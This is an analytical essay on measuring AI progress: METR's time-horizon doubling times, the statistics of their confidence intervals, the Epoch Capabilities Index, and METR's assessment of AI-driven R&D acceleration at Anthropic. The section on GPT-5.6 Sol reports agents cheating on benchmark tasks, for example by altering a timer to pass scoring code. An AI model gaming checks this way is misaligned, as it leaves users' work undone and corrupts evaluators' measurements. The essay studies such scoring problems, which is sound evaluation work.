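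Some independent evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI published its base models' log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. But the base models improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a huge gain by GPT-6.2. Ge and colleagues seem to have been right about the plateau, at least at OpenAI, but wrong to treat it as the end of the curve. However, OpenAI's set of unseen text is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement.

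### Why METR has several doubling times

The familiar seven months, or 196 days, is only one of METR's doubling times. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it published these, with 95 percent intervals where it gave them:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth per year, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
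| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth per year.

The table's rows differ only in starting date, while its columns differ in the tasks and some of the models. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of its 33 models on the enlarged suite. It couldn't easily run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new tools, so the fit since 2019 uses their old horizons, which helps explain why that fit's doubling time didn't change.

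Changing the tasks can alter the measured growth rate even when the models and their release dates stay the same. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 877 days apart. On the first suite, their horizons were 5.4 and 138 minutes, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 188 days. On the enlarged suite, GPT-4's horizon fell to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose to 214, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

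The January figures also predate a correction METR made in March 2026. A mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes, had affected its measurements.

### Noise, a new pace or a continuing bend

The faster growth that Kwa and colleagues noticed in March 2025 appears to have continued, which suggests it was not just chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes on the enlarged suite in February 2025. At the older rate of one doubling every 196 days, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of about 3 hours 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was about 5 hours.

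*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast made before that result. Extending the old trend from Claude Opus 4.5 implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The author's median forecast was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had covered half the distance to that median. Faisal reports a horizon of a working week, about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra, though METR had changed its tasks again by then.

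Luck alone is now unlikely to explain the recent trend, but its exact pace is still uncertain. Lee pointed out in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the jump of the previous few months was real or a statistical artifact, because the strongest models had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR gave no confidence interval for its doubling times since 2024. The recent slope depends heavily on tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks.

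Two known weaknesses of the method probably don't explain the faster growth. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times hardly affects the doubling time. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is also an unlikely explanation, even though models crossed it in 2023 and 2024, because METR's published horizons follow the models' underlying ability almost perfectly. A steeper line in those horizons therefore means that ability on these tasks grew faster.

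It is tempting to read the sequence of 196, 131 and 89 days as evidence that growth is still accelerating. A single change of pace would produce the same pattern. Suppose horizons doubled every 7 months from 2019 to the end of 2023 and every 3 months in 2024 and 2025. Someone who measured the average pace up to the end of 2025 would get these results:

| Start of the measurement | Doublings by the end of 2025 | Average doubling time |
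|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 16.6 | 5.1 months |
| January 2023 | 9.7 | 3.7 months |
| January 2024 | 8 | 3 months |

The estimated doubling time falls as the fit's start date moves later, even though the pace changed only once. If growth were still accelerating, the estimate would also keep shrinking as new models came out, but the published figures don't show that. METR's estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days in January and about 110 days in November. The two estimates use different tasks, so the increase isn't evidence of a slowdown. The simplest reading is that growth became roughly twice as fast around 2024 and has stayed near that pace.

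### Reasons for the trend to last or end

Predicting that the next point will fall on the line requires some idea of what has been pushing horizons up and whether it can continue, because a good fit alone gives no reason to expect it.

Part of the answer may lie in how errors accumulate over a long task. Ge and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues showing that ever smaller gains in accuracy on single steps can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model completes. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5 percent accuracy that rises to 138 steps, and at 99.75 percent to 277. The length doubles each time, although accuracy rises by only half a point and then a quarter of a point. Horizons can therefore grow exponentially as long as developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals, but this doesn't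 explain why they should be able to do so.

The usual explanation for exponential growth is that developers keep multiplying the computing power and money they put in. Suppose the horizon doubles whenever computing power does. If computing power quadruples every year, the horizon doubles every six months. If computing power then grows by only a factor of 1.5 a year, the horizon doubles about every 20 months. Growth would be exponential in both periods, but a forecast based on the first would be badly wrong in the second.

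Training compute can't keep growing fourfold a year for long, because at constant prices a $1 billion training budget would reach $1 trillion in five years. Better chips and more efficient training methods can postpone the point at which developers run short of money, chips or electricity.

**Training on verifiable tasks.** Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the faster pace since 2024. It works best where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, which tests models without outside tools, a setup neglected in recent reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

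If this is the cause, the fast pace may be temporary. A new kind of training can grow very quickly while it uses a small share of a company's computing power. For example, if a hypothetical company's total computing power grows fourfold a year and the part used for reinforcement learning grows twentyfold, that part would go from 4 percent of the total to 20 percent after one year and all of it after two. It could then grow no faster than the total. On this account, the doubling time for horizons should return to roughly its old value in 2026 or 2027. Judging by METR's figure of 3.6 months, it hadn't done so by November 2026.

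Base models learn mostly from human-written text, and the supply of good new text grows slowly. In programming and mathematics, developers can get around this by generating problems and training the model to solve them, though this takes more computing power. That would help sustain METR's trend, because METR's tasks are of this kind. It would help much less with work whose results a program can't score.

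Faster-than-exponential growth requires a cause that grows stronger as models improve, and AI's contribution to its own development is the obvious candidate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that contribution at one company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before October 2025 and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

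METR was confident that the company hadn't simply scaled up its training compute faster. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

That estimate is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a competing account, cited by Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings differ greatly on how much of the acceleration could be due to AI, but they don't flatly contradict each other, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs.

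Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Better models speed up research, but each improvement may take more research than the last, so whether the acceleration compounds depends on which effect is larger. In the first table of this section, each doubling takes 8 percent less time than the one before. If each also required about 9 percent more work, the two effects would cancel and growth would be exponential. If the work increased faster than that, the doubling time would lengthen.

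METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't check this because, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

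## How precise the figures are near the limit of the test

The newest points on METR's chart matter most for judging whether growth has sped up, but they are also the least certain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein warning that the staff mean it when they call the measurement "extremely noisy".

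Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year before Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of one hour on the same suite. Over that year, horizons doubled about every five months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, or every two months if it was 66 hours. METR's trend line is steadier because it draws on many models, but a single strong result is poor evidence about the recent pace.

### Why the upper end comes loose

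A model's estimated horizon rises when it succeeds on long tasks and falls when it fails them. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, very few failures remain to constrain the estimate.

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite take people 16 hours or longer. Suppose these five results were all that anyone knew about a model, and that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.8, roughly as on METR's own tasks. The horizon would then depend on the number solved as follows:

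| 16-hour tasks solved, out of five | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours |
| 2 | 10 hours |
| 3 | 26 hours |
| 4 | 82 hours |
| 5 | no upper limit |

The fourth success more than triples the estimated horizon, and the fifth leaves the estimate with no upper limit. A model with a true horizon of 16 hours would solve all five tasks only 3 percent of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence that the horizon is longer than that. But a model with a horizon of 160 hours would get a perfect score 52 percent of the time, and one with a horizon of 1,600 hours would get one 90 percent of the time. Five tasks are too few to distinguish those two models with any confidence, even though one horizon is ten times the other.

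METR's real fit uses results from all its tasks, which reduces these swings but doesn't eliminate them. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. An increase from 8 to 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

The estimate becomes unstable well before a model has solved every task. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached that point, yet of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and only 4 reliably.

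### What the intervals cover

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, a method that treats the existing data as a stand-in for all the data METR might have collected. METR draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, and fits a new curve to the result. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons as the interval.

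A few failures matter so much because the method allows repeats, which leaves any given family out of a little over a third of the draws. If a model's only failures on long tasks come from three families, all three are missing from about one draw in twenty, and almost nothing limits the horizon in those draws. The top of a 95 percent interval depends on the highest one in forty draws, so it can take almost any value.

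The table compares several of METR's intervals. The last two columns give the distance from the estimate to each end, as a factor.

| Model and suite | Estimate | 95% interval | Factor down | Factor up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, enlarged suite | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, enlarged suite | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
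| Claude Opus 4.6, enlarged suite | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, enlarged suite | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The lower end of each interval stays within a factor of two or three of the estimate, but the upper end varies much more. Adding long tasks in January 2026 nearly halved the ratio of the upper end to the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, but a stronger model arrived within weeks, and its interval was wide again.

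The hardest tasks in METR's suite take people about 30 hours, and the intervals for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 both extend far beyond that. Their upper ends depend on the assumption that the logistic curve keeps its shape at lengths where METR had no tasks, so the narrower interval for Mythos Preview doesn't mean that METR knew its horizon better.

A 95 percent interval also looks more discouraging than a narrower one would. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post about METR's benchmark, points out that METR could have reported a one-sigma interval, which should contain the true value about 70 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, that interval would run from about 8 to 29 hours, assuming the error on each side is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. This is a fairer picture of where the horizon probably lies, though the upper end is still almost four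 times the lower.

One model can be more capable than another even when their intervals overlap. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the announcement of the enlarged suite, explains that the intervals describe how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. Two models on the chart were mostly tested on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise both estimates. Claude Opus 4.6's interval extends below METR's estimate of roughly 6 hours for GPT-5.2, yet Lee is sure that Claude Opus 4.6 is the better model but doubts that anyone can say by how much.

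Estimates can change even when the tasks stay the same. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the first suite under both the old and the new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78 and GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6. All the new values fell within the old intervals. Random variation between runs accounts for part of these changes, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, so the program around a model can also affect its score.

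The bootstrap does not vary the human time assigned to each task or the rule for deciding whether a run succeeded, though both affect the horizon. METR had measured human times for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in its first suite. In the enlarged suite, it had measured times for only 5 of 31 such tasks and estimated the rest. The extra tasks narrowed the intervals, but part of that gain came from treating estimated times as exact.

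Some readers warned early on against making too much of one estimate. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a reanalysis of Claude Opus 4.5's result, favoured a horizon around the 15th to 20th percentile of METR's interval. That would mean the horizon had doubled every five or six months since Claude Opus 4, with no dramatic jump. Its author also predicted that GPT-5.2 would get a long 50% horizon because of the mix of tasks in the suite. It did, though a real gain in ability would also have produced a long horizon.

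### The correction of March 2026

When METR corrected its regularization mistake on 3 March 2026, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20 percent. Regularization penalizes extreme values, which usually favours a flatter slope.

A slightly flatter curve barely changes a weak model's estimated horizon but can lengthen a strong model's considerably. Suppose the odds of success should fall by a factor of 1.8 with each doubling of task length, and the penalty reduces that factor to 1.75 while leaving the predicted success rate on half-hour tasks unchanged. A model with a true horizon of one hour would then be estimated at 62 minutes, and one with a true horizon of 12 hours at just over 14 hours. The second estimate is further off because the error in slope accumulates over the more than four doublings between half an hour and 12 hours.

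This may explain why Becker recalled a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while the chart showed 12 hours, or 17 percent less, by the beginning of April.

The correction is small compared with the confidence intervals. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 20 percent cut to a model's horizon sets it back about five weeks on the trend. But the error ran in one direction and grew with the horizon, so it made the recent part of the trend slightly too steep. Testing more models in the same way would not have averaged it out.

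### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May 2026. According to Marcus, panic quickly spread on Twitter. One user joked that time horizons would reach 580 times the age of the universe. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Marcus describes as usually sober, worried that the model had "broken" the graph, so nobody could still measure the limits of AI capabilities.

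Marcus called this worry a red herring because the same tasks still left room for improvement at stricter success rates. He compared the more excited extrapolations to expecting a baby that doubles its weight in four months to keep doubling at that rate until it leaves for college.

From the start, METR gave the horizon as at least 16 hours and called this "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks" (quoted by Metavert from The Decoder). It also noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing task suite.

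A test that is too easy can't provide evidence of enormous ability, so the people who panicked were wrong to treat the lack of an upper limit as a sign of it. The best-supported part of METR's result was the lower end of the interval, 8.5 hours, which is less than the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 three months earlier.

Marcus is right that a stricter success rate kept METR's estimate further below the limit of its test. In METR's original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at roughly 3 to 4 hours. METR has far more tasks around that length than at 16 hours, so it should see plenty of both successes and failures there.

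If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon reaches 16 hours only seven to nine months after the 50% horizon does, because the four- to sixfold gap between them is just 2 to 2.6 doublings. A 95% horizon would take longer to reach 16 hours, but METR would need many more tasks to measure it well.

The stricter rate also doesn't answer Wildeford's worry, which was about the most a model can do. It helps someone decide whether to let an agent work unsupervised, because that depends on how often the agent fails. But judging whether a model is capable of something dangerous requires an upper limit on its abilities, and a model that succeeds at a dangerous task only half the time is still dangerous.

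*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives an example of what happens when tests can no longer set an upper limit on AI capability. One of Anthropic's safety thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Part of the evidence that Claude fell short of it was that researchers said it couldn't do this work. Their judgement is useful, but it is harder to check than a failed test run.

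### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR considered none of these figures robust.

An agent might cheat on a task, for example by altering the timer when it has to make a program faster. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before it finalizes the scores. This works well enough when cheating is rare, but when it is common on long tasks, the decision about how to count it can affect the estimate more than anything else.

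Suppose an agent makes six attempts at each of five 16-hour tasks. Of the 30 runs, 12 succeed honestly, 6 fail honestly, and 12 pass the scoring code by cheating. With odds that fall by a factor of 1.8 per doubling, as before, these runs alone give:

| Treatment of the 12 cheating runs | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 12 of 30 | 10 hours |
| Leave them out | 12 of 18 | 36 hours |
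| Count them as successes | 24 of 30 | 82 hours |

Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that the agent could not have completed those tasks honestly, which underestimates an agent that cheated only because it was quicker. Leaving them out assumes that the agent would have succeeded as often as it did in its honest runs, which is too generous if it mostly cheats when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures how well the agent can get past the scoring code, which is a real ability but different from being able to complete the tasks honestly.

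The shortest of the three horizons, which counts cheating runs as failures, is the most useful for a user who wants the work done, because cheating leaves it undone even if the agent could have done it. It is also the one to compare with older models if METR treated their cheating as failure. It isn't a reliable upper limit on ability, because an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating.

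The three values range from 11.3 to 270 hours, a difference of about 4.6 doublings, which would take more than 16 months at METR's latest rate. GPT-5.6 Sol falls behind Claude Mythos Preview under the strictest rule but is more than four doublings ahead under the most lenient. A confidence interval around any one of the values doesn't account for the choice of rule.

Scoring mistakes can also make agents look less capable than they are. Metavert describes cases from January 2026 in which agents lost marks for aiming for a score threshold stated in their instructions, although they had followed the instructions correctly. Stricter scoring therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate horizon. METR needs tasks whose instructions and scoring code define success in the same way, which gets harder to ensure as tasks grow longer and offer more ways to reach a passing score.

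### A longer test in November 2026

When a test becomes too easy, the obvious remedy is to add harder tasks. Lee suggests tasks that take people 40, 80 and 160 hours, which he thought would keep the benchmark useful for at least another couple of years if progress continued at the old pace. He reasons that METR had not added such tasks because of the money and time they require. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to find the time.

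Three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost at least $720,000, whereas timing people for the original benchmark cost about $150,000, according to a METR researcher. Some attempts would fail and yield no completion time. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* says that researchers spent several years of combined work on the human times for HCAST and RE-Bench, and that those times are still incomplete.

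Kinniment and colleagues presented METR's rebuilt measure, Time Horizon 2, on 20 November 2026. They concluded in the title of their post that AI models are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks and open-ended tasks that require judgement, and that models did worse on the open-ended tasks than on coding.

Faisal reports a horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week, for GPT-6 Astra. Every task in the previous suite was shorter than that, so METR could have estimated such a horizon with that suite only by extending a curve beyond its data.

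Adding longer tasks reduces the uncertainty at the upper end of the estimate. If the new tasks extend well beyond a week, even the strongest models should fail many of them, so the point where the curve crosses 50 percent will lie between tasks they complete and tasks they fail. An estimate of 40 hours from such a suite is much better founded than the same estimate from a suite whose longest task takes 30 hours.

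The human times are a harder problem because more runs will not reveal a systematic error in them. METR estimates the lengths of the new tasks, and such estimates were already the weak point of the longest tasks in January. ErnestScribbler tested an error that moved horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, a 40-hour horizon could really be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that the link between human time and difficulty could change on longer tasks, and their warning also applies to the new suite. Kinniment and colleagues include one appendix of diagnostics and another on estimating difficulty and timing people. Such checks can reveal tasks that are unexpectedly easy or hard for models, but they can't establish how long a person would have taken on a task that nobody has finished.

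Defects in new tasks can also take months to find. When METR enlarged its suite in January, researchers had been using the 170 original tasks for most of a year. METR removed 15 of them and revised another 53, together two-fifths of the total, mostly because instructions were confusing, agents could easily cheat, or the scoring code contained errors. It gave 26 of the revised tasks new human times. There is no reason to expect longer, newer tasks to have fewer defects, and each one takes more effort to check.

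Comparing the one-week horizon with earlier points on the chart doesn't give a reliable rate of recent growth. The rise from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, released about seven months later, is 1.7 doublings, or one every four months, which seems to fit the trend. However, 40 hours lies inside the old intervals for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, so the older models' horizons may already have been that long. The change of tasks adds further uncertainty, as it did in January. A reliable growth rate requires testing old and new models on the same tasks.

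Time Horizon 2 will need replacing too. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, making tasks four times as long extends the test's useful life by about seven months, but each human attempt takes four times as long and costs four times as much. A 640-hour task would take one person 16 weeks of full-time work, and the horizon METR was trying to measure would double in that time.

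## Combined capability indices and the claim that progress is speeding up

METR has to replace its test whenever models become too capable for it to measure. A combined index avoids this by merging many benchmarks, so newer ones can still measure progress when older ones saturate. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version, and in November 2026 METR used it to estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

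### How 41 benchmarks become one number

The ECI assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. In Epoch AI's formula, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the same logistic function that METR uses. A model should score 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises above that. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

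| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar capability well but saturates soon, while WeirdML separates them less sharply over a much wider range.

METR sets the difficulty of its tasks in advance, based on how long they take humans. Epoch AI has no such measure, so it estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes this approach, in which models tested on several benchmarks allow researchers to compare results across them.

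Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark and a newer model scores 88 percent, which puts the newer model 20 points higher. The newer model scores only 12 percent on a hard benchmark, which puts that benchmark's difficulty 20 points above the newer model. If the latest model scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark, it is 40 points above the old model, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

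Epoch AI does this for all models and benchmarks at once and reports a 90 percent interval around each model's capability. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near either end are weak evidence of how capable the model is.

### What a point means

The predictions depend only on α(C − D). Multiplying every capability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would adding 100 to every capability and difficulty. Epoch AI therefore has to set the scale, which it does by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, so GPT-5's 15 percent higher score does not mean that it is 15 percent more capable.

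As with METR's time horizons, whether growth looks linear or exponential depends on the unit. The ECI's capability score, C, corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon in METR's formula. If the two measure the same ability, a series of models that gains a fixed number of ECI points each year also multiplies its time horizon by a fixed factor each year, so the same progress can be linear on the ECI and exponential in hours.

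In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports that about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR had tested. By this rule of thumb, a gain of 15 points a year would mean three doublings a year, or one every four months.

This correlation comes from one sample of models and is much less trustworthy beyond it. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The longest horizon on the 80% chart that Naam reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching 30 to 40 hours would take about three more doublings, or 15 to 17 index points, and METR's sample can't be used to check any of them. If each doubling in this range took seven points instead of five, a gain of 16 points would bring the horizon to under 20 hours. Even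 a correct conversion would only predict horizons on tasks like METR's, and Naam finds far shorter horizons in OpenAI's records of its own research.

Epoch AI's fit for the ECI uses no release dates, so the index would level off if models stopped improving on hard benchmarks. Naam's further claim that the ECI is designed to reflect exponential growth is therefore overstated.

### The public index since 2024

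Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. By the five-point rule, the earlier pace corresponds to a doubling time of seven and a half months and the later one to four months, close to METR's older and newer figures. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the rule comes from METR's horizons.

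In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also fitted individual metrics well, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate. It also acknowledges that its method of detecting accelerations assumed the pace changed on a single date, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual.

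The public index shows little sign of a further acceleration. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, found a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when the industry was already progressing at the faster rate. A doubling at Anthropic would therefore be in addition to the acceleration that Epoch AI found.

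### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic built its internal index by adapting Epoch AI's code and adding its own benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, an unofficial reference page about the organization, the index covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable. This is another problem for Todd's estimate, which applied a rule based on the public index to the internal one.

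The internal index first pointed to a marked acceleration in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads about 153 points for Claude Opus 4.6 off Anthropic's graph and about 161 for Mythos Preview, two months later. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. But Anthropic's own estimates show how much the speed-up depended on where the new trend line began:

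| Start of the faster period | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

By the five-point rule, 67.4 points a year would mean that horizons double every four weeks. A line this short reflects one unusually strong model more than it reflects a trend.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher still because it included newer, unreleased models.

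### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic refused a small number of data requests and could redact any non-public information from the published report.

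The most valuable data were about three models that Anthropic had trained between July and October but not released. METR didn't ask to try these models and relied on Anthropic's scores. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts it on the same timeline as the public models.

METR found that scores on the internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier pace was about 15 points a year, as in the estimates from April, the new pace is about 28.5. Under the five-point rule, horizons would then double about every two months instead of every four. After a year, they would be roughly six times as long as they would have been at the earlier pace.

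The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Rodriguez reports that almost every version of the analysis still gave an estimate near two, so the lowest values may be outliers.

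METR also based its overall judgement on the other evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

### A jump, a slow start or a lasting change

Ord's objection is that Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4 times. METR itself raises the possibility that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. Invented adjustments to the figures above show how much each could matter:

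| Reading of the data | Old pace, points a year | New pace, points a year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 15 | 28.5 | 1.9 |
| 7.5 points of the year's gain were a one-off jump | 15 | 21 | 1.4 |
| The old pace would normally have been 20 | 20 | 28.5 | 1.4 |
| Both | 20 | 21 | 1.05 |

Either adjustment alone leaves a substantial acceleration, but the two together remove nearly all of it.

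The unreleased models are the best public evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at released models can argue for one jump at Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace otherwise. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because their scores continue along the steeper line. Three more models are a real test of Ord's reading, though they come from one company within about four months.

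The objection that the comparison period was slow is harder to dismiss. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. METR's own figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Rodriguez writes that the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced after checking the comparison against public data.

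A company can improve faster while it catches up with the leaders, without the field as a whole speeding up, and this effect ends when it reaches the front. A total can also grow faster even if none of its parts speeds up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows this with revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined growth for leading AI companies went from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025, and to an annualized eightfold in 2026. Similarly, the best score on a capability index can start rising faster when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

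### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which is different from doing 80 percent of the research. If the pace of progress went from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace would have been 1.2 without that contribution. Current progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, or somewhat more if AI was already helping before October 2025.

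METR reached the figure largely by elimination. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher told METR that people now find promising directions because they can give Claude ten ideas and see which work. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

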